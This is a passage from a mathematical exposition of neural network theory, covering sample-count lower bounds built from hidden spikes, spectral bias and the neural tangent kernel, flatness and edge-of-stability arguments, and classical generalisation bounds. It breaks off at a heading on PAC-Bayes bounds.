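Classical approximation has no such gap. For functions with k bounded derivatives, m samples achieve the same rate, m^{−k/d}, as m polynomial coefficients. Roughly m bits are enough to specify any function in $U_\alpha$ to within m^{−α}, but m point values may not determine those bits.

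The average error behaves much better. For ten variables, two hidden layers and α = 2, Grohs and Voigtlaender's theorems give these rates:

| Quantity to approximate | Some algorithm reaches | No algorithm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| f, in uniform error | 1/15 | 1/15 |
| f, in root-mean-square error | 1/3 | 7/6 |
| the integral of f, fixed points | 2/5 | 5/3 |
| the integral of f, random points | 5/6 | 5/3 |

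At a rate of 1/3, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 takes about a million samples, and this exponent does not depend on the number of variables. For the integral, averaging the values at random points already achieves a rate of 1/2, so there is little left to gain. Whatever α is, the rate never exceeds 3/2 for the root-mean-square error or 2 for the integral. The algorithms behind the middle column may still be too slow to use.

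### A spike between the samples

The proof for the uniform error hides a spike from the algorithm. Let $s_j$ be the one-variable spike of the first section, with half-width δ and centre $p_j$, and combine d of them:

$$s(x) = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j(x_j) - (d-1)\Big).$$

No $s_j$ exceeds 1, so the sum can exceed d − 1 only where all d terms are positive. The function s is therefore zero outside a cube of half-width δ around p, and it equals 1 at p. A network with two hidden layers and 3d + 1 hidden neurons (7 for two variables, 31 for ten) computes it. With more than one variable, a single hidden layer cannot produce a spike confined in every direction. The theorem therefore requires L ≥ 3, and Grohs and Voigtlaender leave open whether a similar result holds for shallower networks.

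We divide the input cube into cells of side 2δ. If there are fewer samples than cells, at least one cell contains no sample, and we place the spike s there. Both s and −s are zero at every sample point, so the algorithm receives the same data for both and returns the same answer h. At the centre of the cell, s and −s differ by 2, so h is wrong by at least 1 for one of them.

The argument also applies to random sampling. With twice as many cells as samples, at least half the cells are empty, so the samples miss a spike in a randomly chosen cell at least half the time. Berner and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on uniform accuracy, extend the result to algorithms that choose each point based on the earlier values, as in active learning. An algorithm that has received only zeros chooses its next point the same way whether or not there is a spike elsewhere.

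For spikes a tenth of the range wide (δ = 0.05), there are 100 cells in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. These numbers are too low if the aim is to rule out spikes at every position, because s fills only a diamond in the middle of its cell, with 1/d! of the cell's volume. To catch every spike, there must be a sample inside the diamond around every possible centre. Equivalently, diamonds of the same size around the samples must cover the whole cube, which takes at least d!/(2δ)^d of them:

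| Width of the spike | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of the range | 200 | 3.6 × 10^16 |
| 1/100 of the range | 20,000 | 3.6 × 10^26 |

A million samples leave large gaps in ten dimensions, wherever they are placed. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that, for any placement of N samples in d dimensions, a random point has at least an even chance of being the centre of a cube with half-width N^{−1/d}/4 that contains no samples. For a million samples, the half-width is 0.00025 in two dimensions and 0.063 in ten, where the empty cube spans an eighth of the range of each variable.

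The spike so far had height 1, but $U_\alpha$ does not admit arbitrarily narrow spikes of that height, because small networks have to approximate them too. Take L = 3 and weights of at most 1. A network with n nonzero weights then has a slope of at most n along each axis. A spike of height η has slope η/δ, so representing it takes about η/δ weights. Networks smaller than this can simply return zero, with an error of η, and the class allows this as long as η ≤ n^{−α}. The tallest admissible spike therefore satisfies, up to constants,

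$$\eta = (\eta/\delta)^{-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \eta = \delta^{\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

Any m samples leave a gap wide enough for a spike with δ of order m^{−1/d}, so an error of order m^{−β} is unavoidable, where β = α/(d(α + 1)). This is the rate in the theorem. For α = 2 and δ = 0.05, the spike's height is about 0.14, and in ten dimensions almost ten billion samples can miss it.

The same limit on the slope yields an algorithm that attains the rate. It samples f on a regular grid and picks a network of suitable size that nearly matches the sampled values. Any other network of that size that matches them can differ from the chosen one only slightly between grid points, because the slopes of both are limited. A regular grid is therefore essentially the best choice of sample points.

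### Other measures of error, and neural operators

A narrow spike contributes little to an average. Its root-mean-square size is about its height times the square root of its volume, or η m^{−1/2}. Grohs and colleagues turn this observation into a bound for every L^p error, the p-th root of the average of |f − A(f)|^p. Here p = 2 gives the root-mean-square error, and larger values of p give more weight to large errors, up to the uniform error at p = ∞. For each p,

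$$\beta \le \frac1p + \frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \lfloor L/2\rfloor}.$$

The 2021 proof for the root-mean-square error combined many spikes, each confined in only one variable. The new proof places a single fully confined spike at a random position with a random sign. For ten variables and any α, this lowers the limit on the rate from 3/2 to 0.6. Ignoring constants, the minimum number of samples for an error of 0.01 rises from 22 to about 2,200. In high dimensions the limit is close to 1/2. The rate of Grohs and Voigtlaender's algorithms also approaches 1/2 as α grows, so in that case little uncertainty remains about the rate for functions that networks approximate very well. It is not known whether the new bound is sharp.

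The same paper treats neural operators, which take a whole function as input. Such a network might map the temperature distribution in a metal plate to the distribution an hour later. Because the input now has infinitely many dimensions, the term with 1/d disappears. For two common designs, deep operator networks and a family that includes the Fourier neural operator, the rate is at most 1/p. When the error is measured as a root mean square, a tenfold gain in guaranteed accuracy takes about a hundred times as much data, however few parameters the operator needs. For the uniform error over a compact set of input functions, the best rate is zero. Grohs and colleagues conclude that operator learning is limited by the information that finite data provide rather than by the expressive power of the models.

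### Sample counts for a given architecture

Rates describe what happens as m grows, and the constants they omit may matter more at realistic sample sizes. Berner and colleagues therefore compute explicit numbers. Their target can be any ReLU network with d inputs, L layers, at most 3d neurons per hidden layer and coefficients of at most c in absolute value. Any algorithm that recovers all such networks to within 1/1024 at every input needs at least

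$$m \ge \big(2\,c^{L}\,(3d)^{L-2}\big)^d$$

samples. Take two hidden layers (L = 3) and c = 1. For two variables the architecture has 67 parameters, and the bound is 144 samples. For ten variables it has 1,291 parameters and the bound is 6 × 10^17. In the paper's own example, with d = 15, c = 2 and L = 7, the bound is about 10^160, far more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

Even a computer with unlimited power would fail here, because the samples do not contain the necessary information. Older hardness theorems instead concern computing time, showing that fitting a network to given data can be NP-complete, so a fast algorithm probably does not exist.

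The tolerance in these examples is strict, however, because it is an absolute error and some networks in the ten-variable class have outputs of nearly 10,000. For the same class, the general lower bound at tolerance ε is (0.0586/ε)^10 samples, which is less than one sample at a tolerance of 0.06 and so excludes nothing. The paper's upper bound for this class, at a tolerance of 1/1024, is about 4 × 10^69 samples, more than fifty orders of magnitude above the lower bound. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is optimal. They show that some small networks are impossible to recover to high accuracy from any realistic number of samples, but they do not determine the accuracy at which the difficulty begins.

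### Whether real targets contain spikes

These bounds all concern the worst function in a class, and a real task may be much easier. Berner and colleagues leave open whether the bad cases are typical. They defend their choice of class by arguing that a method that outputs networks should at least work when the target is a network. This is a fair test, and in some applications the target is a network, as when someone copies a proprietary model by querying it. But people who train a network to read scans do not believe that the correct diagnosis could be any function the architecture can represent.

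There is some evidence that spikes like those in the proof also occur in networks that were not designed to have them. Berner and colleagues drew the coefficients of "teacher" networks at random and trained "student" networks on samples of their outputs. They ran 8,640 experiments, with one or three input variables and between 100 and 100,000 samples. The largest error was clearly larger than the average error, and with one variable it seemed to stop falling as samples were added. In the hardest case with 100 samples, the student's largest error was 0.0027, eleven times its mean absolute error, because the teacher had narrow spikes that the samples missed. However, networks with random coefficients may be a poor model of practical targets.

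The worst case is harder to dismiss in safety-critical use. A guarantee that the error never exceeds a tolerance implies that the target has no large spike between the samples. The data cannot support this claim, because they would be identical if the spike were there. Inspecting the trained network does not settle the matter either. Its known weights let us bound its slope, which helps with a spike in the network, as in the first section, but not with one in the target. The guarantee must therefore rest on an assumption about the target that we have reason to believe, for example because a physical law limits how fast the quantity can change.

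Grohs and Voigtlaender go further. They write that their findings "disqualify" deep learning where high uniform accuracy is needed, if all one knows is that networks approximate the target well, and they suggest that classical methods may suit such problems better. But with only that knowledge, classical methods fail on this class too, because they also work from samples. They do better only when the target is known to be smooth, and one could also use that knowledge to design a network.

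### Assumptions that restore good rates

Uniform recovery takes fewer samples when the functions are smooth enough. With ten variables and 20 bounded derivatives, polynomial methods reach a rate of 20/10 = 2 in uniform error, compared with less than 1/10 for $U_\alpha$. With only two derivatives the rate is 1/5, and an error of 0.01 again takes about 10^10 samples, ignoring constants. Converting the fitted polynomial into a network gives a network with a uniform guarantee, but Berner and colleagues point out that this is very different from deep learning in practice, because most of the network's coefficients would be fixed in advance. Uniform recovery is also feasible for polynomials with few nonzero terms and for certain function spaces defined by a bounded kernel (a function that measures the similarity of two inputs).

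Smoothness has a similar effect on networks trained on noisy data, where the guarantee is for the average error. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews results in which the mean-square error for m samples and d variables falls as m^{−2k/(2k+d)}, up to logarithmic factors, when the target has smoothness k. With ten variables, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 requires about 10^14 samples for k = 2 and 10^5 for k = 20. The analysis assumes that training reaches the minimum of the empirical risk. The review also presents guarantees that include the training algorithm, a form of gradient descent, for a special architecture of many small networks in parallel.

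Bounds on the weights have a more limited effect on the uniform error. Suppose that the squares of the entries in each weight matrix and each bias vector sum to at most 1. Then no network in the class can stretch distances, and Berner and colleagues' upper bound becomes (√d/ε)^d. For a tolerance of 0.1, this is a practical 200 samples with two variables but an impractical 10^15 with ten. Their lower bound also becomes much weaker, and for ten variables it requires more than one sample only when the tolerance is below 1/7,680. Tight weight bounds therefore delay the exponential growth until finer accuracies but do not remove it. Grohs and Voigtlaender reach a similar conclusion about weight decay, the common practice of penalising large weights during training. The weight bounds must also hold for the target function itself. Penalising the trained network's weights keeps that network from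 developing steep spikes, but it does not change the function the network is meant to reproduce.

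## Why training learns low frequencies and smooth functions first

A network with more parameters than examples can fit the same data in infinitely many ways, and some of those fits fluctuate wildly between the sample points. Trained networks usually don't. One explanation, from harmonic analysis, is that gradient descent fits the slow variations of the target before the fast ones, so it tends to reach a smooth fit first. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias, or the frequency principle. "Frequency" here means how fast the output changes as the input changes, not how much fine detail an image contains. A photograph of grass is full of detail, but the function that labels it "grass" may vary slowly from one photograph to the next.

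### Training a very wide network

Take the squared loss ½ Σ (f(x_i) − y_i)² over the training examples, and let gradient descent take very small steps, so that the parameters θ move continuously in time t. By the chain rule, the output at any input x then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x, x_i)\,\big(f(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x').$$

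The function K measures how far a step that corrects the output at x′ also moves the output at x. In an ordinary network, K changes as the parameters move. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) gave K its name and proved that, with suitable scaling of the weights, K approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and then stays constant during training. With so many weights, each needs to move only slightly for the output to change a great deal. The network therefore behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters, which is linear in θ, and the loss becomes convex.

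The rest is linear algebra. Collect the errors at the training points in a vector e and the values K(x_i, x_j) in a matrix, also called K. Then de/dt = −Ke. The matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so we can split e into eigenvectors, and the component $c_j$ along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ satisfies

$$c_j(t) = c_j(0)\,e^{-\lambda_j t}.$$

Components with large eigenvalues disappear quickly and those with small eigenvalues linger. It remains to find out which functions have the large eigenvalues.

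### Two frequencies on a circle

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) answers this for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and inputs spread evenly around a circle. The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenvectors are sines and cosines. The eigenvalue is 1/(π²k²) for odd frequencies k from 3 upwards, and nearly the same for even ones.

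Suppose the target is cos 3θ + cos 9θ, where θ now stands for the angle, and that the network starts out close to zero. The two eigenvalues are about 0.0113 and 0.00125, so after time t the network has learned

$$f_t(\theta) \approx (1 - e^{-0.0113\,t})\cos 3\theta + (1 - e^{-0.00125\,t})\cos 9\theta .$$

The unit of time depends on the step size and the number of samples. At t = 266 the network has learned 95% of the slow wave but only 28% of the fast one, which takes nine times as long to reach 95% (t ≈ 2,395). Stopping at t = 266 therefore leaves out most of the fast wave, which helps if that wave is noise in the labels but hurts if it is part of the signal. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2022) compares this effect to a penalty that weights each component by the inverse of its eigenvalue. On the circle, such a penalty is roughly the average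 squared slope of the function.

The theory predicts that the time needed to learn a wave is proportional to the square of its frequency, k. Basri and colleagues tested this by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its initial value. The measured exponents were 1.94 for a shallow network, 1.94 for one with five hidden layers and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and skip connections. On a sphere in three dimensions, the predicted exponent is 3, and the measured exponents for networks with biases were 2.87 and 3.13. For unit vectors with d coordinates, the calculations suggest a training time roughly proportional to k^d. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency would then make training take about a thousand times as long.

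Small changes to the network or the data alter this preference for low frequencies. Since max(0, t) = (t + |t|)/2, a neuron without a bias term is a linear function plus an even one, and no sum of such neurons contains an odd frequency above 1. When Basri and colleagues trained such a network on 51 points of cos 3θ, it fitted the points using only even frequencies and was badly wrong between them. In *The Spectral Bias of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2022), a kernel for networks that multiply signals together learned the higher frequencies much faster than the standard kernel. According to *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (2020), the number of training steps needed is inversely proportional to the density of the data. A network therefore learns fine detail last in a system's rare operating conditions, which contribute few examples.

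### The experiments

Researchers observed this phenomenon before they calculated it. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 neurons on 200 points of a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the waves from lowest to highest frequency, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. They also added waves to the labels of handwritten digits from two classes. Low-frequency waves harmed the network's performance on clean validation data, but high-frequency waves hardly changed its best validation result, which came early, before the network had fitted them.

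*Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses two indirect methods to look for the effect in image data, because a full Fourier transform in 784 dimensions is infeasible. One computes frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. The other averages the labels and the network's outputs over neighbouring images, then compares the error in this smoothed part with the error in the remainder. On handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the low-frequency part converged first, including in the large image network VGG16.

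Xu and colleagues also proved a theorem for networks with one hidden layer and tanh activation. If the weights are small, the lower of any two frequencies that the network has yet to fit contributes the larger gradient for every parameter, except in an exponentially small fraction of weight settings. This happens because the Fourier transform of a smooth activation such as tanh falls off rapidly. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the argument to deep networks.

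The bias towards low frequencies harms generalisation when the target function is dominated by high ones. An example is the parity of ten inputs, each +1 or −1, which is their product. Flipping any single input changes the product's sign, so all of parity's energy lies at the highest frequencies. When Xu and colleagues trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible input combinations, it fitted low-frequency patterns that the sample happened to contain and failed to generalise to the rest.

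*Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models* (2021) later confirmed this order of learning in classification, finding that the decision boundary of a VGG-type network learned low frequencies before higher ones. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) found that changes which improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower ones near the examples of each class. A good classifier apparently needs to be smooth near the data but can be rough elsewhere.

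The shape of the data also affects which frequencies are easy to learn. Rahaman and colleagues placed their inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and found that adding petals made high frequencies along the curve easier to learn. A slowly varying function of the plane can oscillate quickly along a winding curve. Similarly, if images lie near a curved surface in pixel space, a network that varies slowly as a function of the pixels may still change quickly from one realistic image to another.

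### The objection that linearised models do not learn features

The kernel in the derivation is fixed before training begins. In the limit of infinite width, each hidden neuron barely changes, so training only adjusts the coefficients of random features. Practitioners, however, value deep networks because their hidden layers learn useful features from data. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the derivation's assumptions, which include infinite width, infinitesimal steps, unlimited training time and parameters that stay close to their initial values, and no network in use meets all of them.

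In the circle and sphere calculations, the kernel depends only on the angle between inputs, so it treats all directions alike. With ten coordinates, learning a wave of frequency k takes time of about k^10, even if the wave depends on only one coordinate. A network whose neurons could align with that coordinate would only need to learn a function of one variable.

This objection applies more to the derivation than to the finding that networks learn low frequencies first. Rahaman et al. and Xu et al. saw this order in ordinary networks of finite width. Basri et al. note that their predictions matched real but simple networks, and they leave open whether the predictions hold for large systems. To explain smoothness in networks that learn features, we need an argument that lets the weights change.

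### Small weights mean little bending

One such argument starts from the size of the weights at the end of training, however they got there. Consider a network with one input and one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_k v_k \max(0,\, w_k x - b_k) + c .$$

Neuron k bends the graph at x = b_k/w_k and changes its slope there by |v_k w_k|. Multiplying w_k and b_k by a positive number and dividing v_k by the same number leaves the function unchanged. Under such rescaling, ½(v_k² + w_k²) is smallest when the two weights have equal size, and it then equals |v_k w_k|. The smallest sum of squared weights (excluding biases) that produces f is therefore 2∫|f″|, twice the total change of slope. Pedro Savarese and colleagues proved this in 2019, with a correction for some functions that are steep far to the left and right.

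The slope of the tent from the first section changes by 2 at x = 0 and by 4 at x = ½, for a total of 6. Adding the spike of half-width 0.001, whose slope changes by 1,000, 2,000 and 1,000, raises the total to 4,006. The tent fits the data perfectly with or without the spike, but training that keeps the weights small will avoid the spike. It will not lead to the tent either, because both training examples have the target value ½, and the constant function ½ fits them with no change in slope. That constant is wrong by ½ at the tent's peak. A preference for smooth functions helps only when the samples are dense enough to show the shape of the target.

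With several inputs, a neuron bends the graph along a whole hyperplane. The matching tool is the Radon transform, also used in computed tomography, which integrates a function over every hyperplane. Write Rf(u, t) for the integral of f over the hyperplane with unit normal u at distance t from the origin. Greg Ongie and colleagues showed in 2020 that, for odd d and up to a constant, the quantity that replaces the total change of slope is

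$$\int\!\!\int \Big|\frac{\partial^{\,d+1}}{\partial t^{\,d+1}}\, Rf(u,t)\Big|\,dt\,du .$$

For d = 1 this reduces to ∫|f″|. The functions with a finite norm form a class closely related to the Barron class. The norm involves more derivatives as the dimension grows, and some simple functions have an infinite norm. One example is a pyramid-shaped bump in two or more dimensions, such as the confined spike of the previous section, which one hidden layer can approximate increasingly closely only with ever larger weights. Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak proved in 2021 that fitting n data points with the smallest norm always has a solution with at most n neurons, much as classical splines solve smoothing problems on a line.

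### Flat minima, and how the protection fails

Many engineers train without any penalty on the weights, and the step size may then have some of the same effect. Near a minimum, in a direction where the loss has curvature λ, a step of size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and gradient descent cannot converge to that minimum. In the tent example of the first section, the curvature is 1/16, so any step size above 32 makes the parameter diverge. Experiments by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues in 2020 showed that the largest curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, which they called the "edge of stability".

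A sharp bend in the function usually makes the loss sharply curved, because a small change in a neuron's weights then alters the output at every example where the neuron is active. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, state the consequence for networks with one hidden layer. If the network fits the data exactly and the curvature is at most 2/η, then

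$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\|w_k\|\;g_k \;\le\; \frac1\eta - \frac12 .$$

Without the factors $g_k$, this would be a limit on total bending. Each $g_k$ depends on how many examples lie on each side of the neuron's hyperplane and how far they are from it. It is small when one side has almost no examples.

For examples spread evenly over [0, 1], g is about 0.064 at x = 0.5 and 0.014 at x = 0.3, so the spike at 0.3 adds about 4,000 × 0.014, or 55, to the sum. Gradient descent with a step size above roughly 0.018 cannot settle on a function with this spike, even if no example falls inside it. At x = 0.99, g is less than one millionth, so bends there add almost nothing to the sum.

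In one dimension, the unprotected region is a small interval at each end, but in high dimensions it can take up nearly all of the volume. The outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 65% of its volume in ten dimensions and 99.997% in a hundred. A hyperplane near the surface cuts off a small cap containing few examples, and there is room for an enormous number of different caps. On such data, different neurons can be active on different small sets of examples, and their weights can grow large without making the minimum sharp. Liang and others named this "neural shattering" in an earlier 2025 paper.

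In the extreme case, where the data lie on the surface of a sphere, Liang and colleagues prove that networks can fit any labels perfectly and still pass the flatness condition. One such network gives each of the n examples its own neuron, with a hyperplane that cuts off that example alone. To produce the label y_i, this neuron adds only √2·|y_i|/n² to the sum. For 10,000 examples with labels ±1, the total is 0.00014. The network memorises its data, even if the labels are random, and returns a constant everywhere outside the caps cut off by the hyperplanes. The theorem shows that flatness does not exclude such a network, but not that gradient descent finds one. Basri and colleagues' calculation uses inputs on a sphere, where flatness does not guarantee smoothness, so the two explanations of smoothness work under different conditions.

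Between these extremes, the guarantee worsens steadily as the data move outwards. It improves if the data lie on a few flat pieces of low dimension m inside the input space. The generalisation gap is then at most of order n^{−1/(2m+4)}, whatever the number of input variables. This supports the idea that real images are hard to memorise because they have a simple structure. However, the bound is numerically weak. Ignoring constants, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 takes 10^8 examples for m = 2 and 10^24 for m = 10.

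### Does the optimiser or the architecture deserve the credit?

In all these accounts, networks generalise because of how training chooses among those that fit the data. But networks also generalise with many different optimisers and loss functions, which suggests a common cause. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) replaces the optimiser with a learner that picks uniformly at random from all networks of width W and depth D that have weights in a bounded range and fit the training data to within a tolerance τ.

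They prove that this learner generalises if some small network, of width w and depth d, stays within τ/2 of the target. With high probability, the fraction of new inputs on which the error exceeds τ is at most of order

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

up to logarithms. The large architecture contains the small network in a vast number of versions, because most of the extra weights can vary without affecting the output much. Networks that fit the sample but err elsewhere take up far less volume once n is large. For W = 1,000 and D = 10 the architecture has about nine million parameters, yet if w = 10 and d = 2 the numerator is only 200,000.

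The result weakens the claim that gradient descent's preference for smooth functions is necessary. It does not show that this preference plays no part in practice, and Madhow and Wang say that their learner is not feasible to implement. The theorem also requires that a small network can explain the data, which for medical images is again an assumption. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound becomes about Wε. For W = 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, that is 10, which is vacuous because a probability is never more than 1.

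The two explanations partly overlap. Rahaman and colleagues randomly shifted all the weights of a trained network and found that the high-frequency parts of its output deteriorated before the low-frequency parts. They concluded that the parameters that express high frequencies occupy a small volume, so choosing parameters at random would also favour low frequencies.

Parity functions separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser. A network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of 50 inputs from their sum with about 50 neurons, so the number of examples Madhow and Wang's random learner needs grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reported in 2017 that gradient training fails on parities of this length, so here the optimiser prevents generalisation that the architecture permits. The more plausible explanation is that architecture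 and optimiser both favour simple functions, in somewhat different senses, and that ordinary data suit both.

### What this offers for a particular trained network

Spectral bias describes the order in which errors shrink but does not limit the error that remains. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a guarantee for the output of gradient descent. The result covers networks with L layers and inputs on a sphere, and assumes that the linearised network can separate the two classes with a margin γ. The risk after training on n examples is at most of order L⁶/(γ²n). For five layers and a margin of 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms, this is 1.6 million divided by n, which a large data set could make small. But in the proof the weights stay near their initial values throughout training, and the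 width must be of order L¹⁶/γ⁸. In this example that is about 10¹⁹ neurons per layer, too many to build.

More modestly, we can inspect the weights of the trained network. For one hidden layer, the sum of |v_k|‖w_k‖ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, however the network was trained. For the tent this bound is 6, slightly less than the 6.3 from the spectral norms. If the network has Lipschitz constant K, the target has Lipschitz constant K′, and the network is exact at a sample point a distance r from the new input, then its error at the new input is at most (K + K′)r. This guarantee covers one trained network at one input and does not depend on spectral bias. As in the previous section, K′ has to come from outside knowledge of the target, and r is usually large in high dimension.

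## Bounds on the error on unseen data

The guarantee at the end of the last section covers a single input. The average error over new inputs is easier to control, and the simplest method needs no theory of neural networks. Suppose that an engineer fixes a network f first and then draws n fresh examples, with a loss between 0 and 1 on each. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleadingly good result:

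$$P\big(R(f) - \hat R(f) > t\big) \le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for the margin shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most R̂(f) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. If a network misclassifies 5% of those examples, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its risk is at most about 6.2%, regardless of its size or how it was trained.

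The inequality does not apply to the training examples, because the network was chosen to do well on them. Most of the bounds below are still attempts to derive a guarantee from those examples.

### Bounds for every network at once

Suppose that training can return only one of N networks, all listed before anyone sees the data. For each network, the chance of a gap above t is at most e^{−2nt²}, so the chance that at least one has such a gap is at most Ne^{−2nt²}. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives a margin of √((ln N + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). The margin holds for all N networks simultaneously, a property called uniform convergence. It grows slowly with N because it depends on N only through the logarithm. With 10,000 examples, choosing among a million networks instead of fixing one in advance raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

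Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite set, but on n given inputs a two-class classifier can produce at most 2^n patterns of answers. If the architecture has VC dimension v, it produces at most (en/v)^v patterns once n exceeds v, which is only a power of n. A version of the argument above, with this count in place of N, gives the margin

$$\sqrt{\frac8n\Big(v\ln\frac{2en}{v} + \ln\frac4\delta\Big)} .$$

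With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the bound is 0.33 for a VC dimension of v = 100 and 0.88 for v = 1,000. The VC dimension of a ReLU network is at least of the order of its number of weights, so the bound is vacuous for a network with a million weights.

The VC dimension refers to the least favourable arrangement of inputs. Rademacher complexity uses the actual ones. Toss a fair coin σ_i = ±1 for each training input and ask how well the best classifier in F, with answers ±1, can match the coins:

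$$\mathrm{Rad}(F) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\Big[\max_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F has risk at most R̂(f) + Rad(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). If the networks in F can fit every possible labelling of the n training examples, Rad(F) is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Limiting the size of the weights can bring Rad(F) below 1 even for very large networks, but the usual estimates of it contain the product of the layers' spectral norms divided by √n. For 20 layers with a norm of 3 each, the product is about 3.5 billion, and dividing by √n for a million examples still leaves about 3.5 million.

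### Random labels and double descent

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, published by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues in 2016, made this problem hard to ignore. They replaced every label on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard image networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly but classified only about 10% of new images correctly, as expected from guessing among ten classes. When trained on the true labels, one of these networks, with 1.65 million parameters and no explicit regularisation, classified about 86% of new images correctly.

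A bound on the gap between training and test error that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones. With random labels the gap is 90 percentage points, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least 90 points for the true labels too.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the network that training found. Devansh Arpit and colleagues replied in 2017 that training takes longer on random labels and that, on real labels, networks learn simple patterns first, which fits with spectral bias. The puzzle is also not specific to deep learning, since Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found in 2018 that kernel methods, which have no hidden layers to train, also fit random labels and still generalise well on real ones.

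Classical statistics teaches that test error falls and then rises as a model gains parameters. In 2019 Belkin and others reported that it often falls a second time, a pattern they called double descent. Linear regression shows how this can happen. Take 100 noisy examples with p independent, normally distributed features, and choose the shortest weight vector whenever several fit the data exactly. The part of the mean-square error that comes from the noise, as a multiple of the noise variance, is p/(99 − p) for p < 99 and 100/(p − 101) for p > 101:

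| Features p | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error from noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

When p is close to 100, hardly any choice of weights fits the data, and the weights have to be huge to fit the noise. With many more features, the shortest solution spreads the noise thinly over all of them. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same curve in deep networks in 2019, most clearly when some labels were wrong. In 2020, he and others showed that a well-chosen penalty on the weights can remove the peak. Alicia Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that, in older methods such as decision trees, the second descent appears because the experimenters switch partway to a different way of adding parameters. Under either explanation, the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity.

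Also in 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that in some cases no refinement of uniform convergence can give a useful bound. In one of their examples, the two classes lie on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, and a trained ReLU network classifies new points well. Moving every training point along its radius to the other sphere, and giving it that sphere's label, produces a sample as likely as the original, yet the network gets nearly all of it wrong. Even if a uniform bound covers only the networks that training actually produces, it must hold for all of them on typical samples, including this network on the moved points. The gap it allows between error on the sample and error on new data must therefore be close to 1.

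The mismatch in this example is harmless in itself, because the network's error on the altered sample is higher than its risk, and a guarantee only has to rule out an error that is lower than the risk. Jeffrey Negrea and colleagues replied in 2020 that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler predictor close to the trained network and separately bound the difference between the two. The successful bounds for large networks also rely on a simpler predictor, but they usually cover only that predictor and not the original network.

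### Counting bits instead of parameters

The union bound gave every network the same margin. It is better to give simple networks a smaller one. Before seeing the data, choose a code that writes each network f as a string of K(f) bits, such that no string is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^{−K(f)} then add up to at most 1. Allow network f a failure probability of δ·2^{−K(f)}, and insert this in Hoeffding's inequality. The failure probabilities of all the networks add up to at most δ, so with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

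$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + \sqrt{\frac{K(f)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} \quad\text{for every } f \text{ at once.}$$

For n = 60,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits into 8,000 bits has a margin of about 0.22. A network with a million 32-bit weights has a margin of 13.6, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1. To keep the margin at 0.1, the description can use at most about one bit for every 35 examples.

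The bound distinguishes Zhang and colleagues' two cases. Specifying 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that fits them almost certainly needs a description at least about that long. With 50,000 examples, a description of that length gives a margin of 1.07. A network that has found a real pattern may have a much shorter description, and therefore a smaller margin.

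The certifier has to fix the code in advance, but doesn't have to count bits for anything else fixed in advance. If a network's makers pretrained it on other data, only the bits needed to describe later changes to its weights count.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

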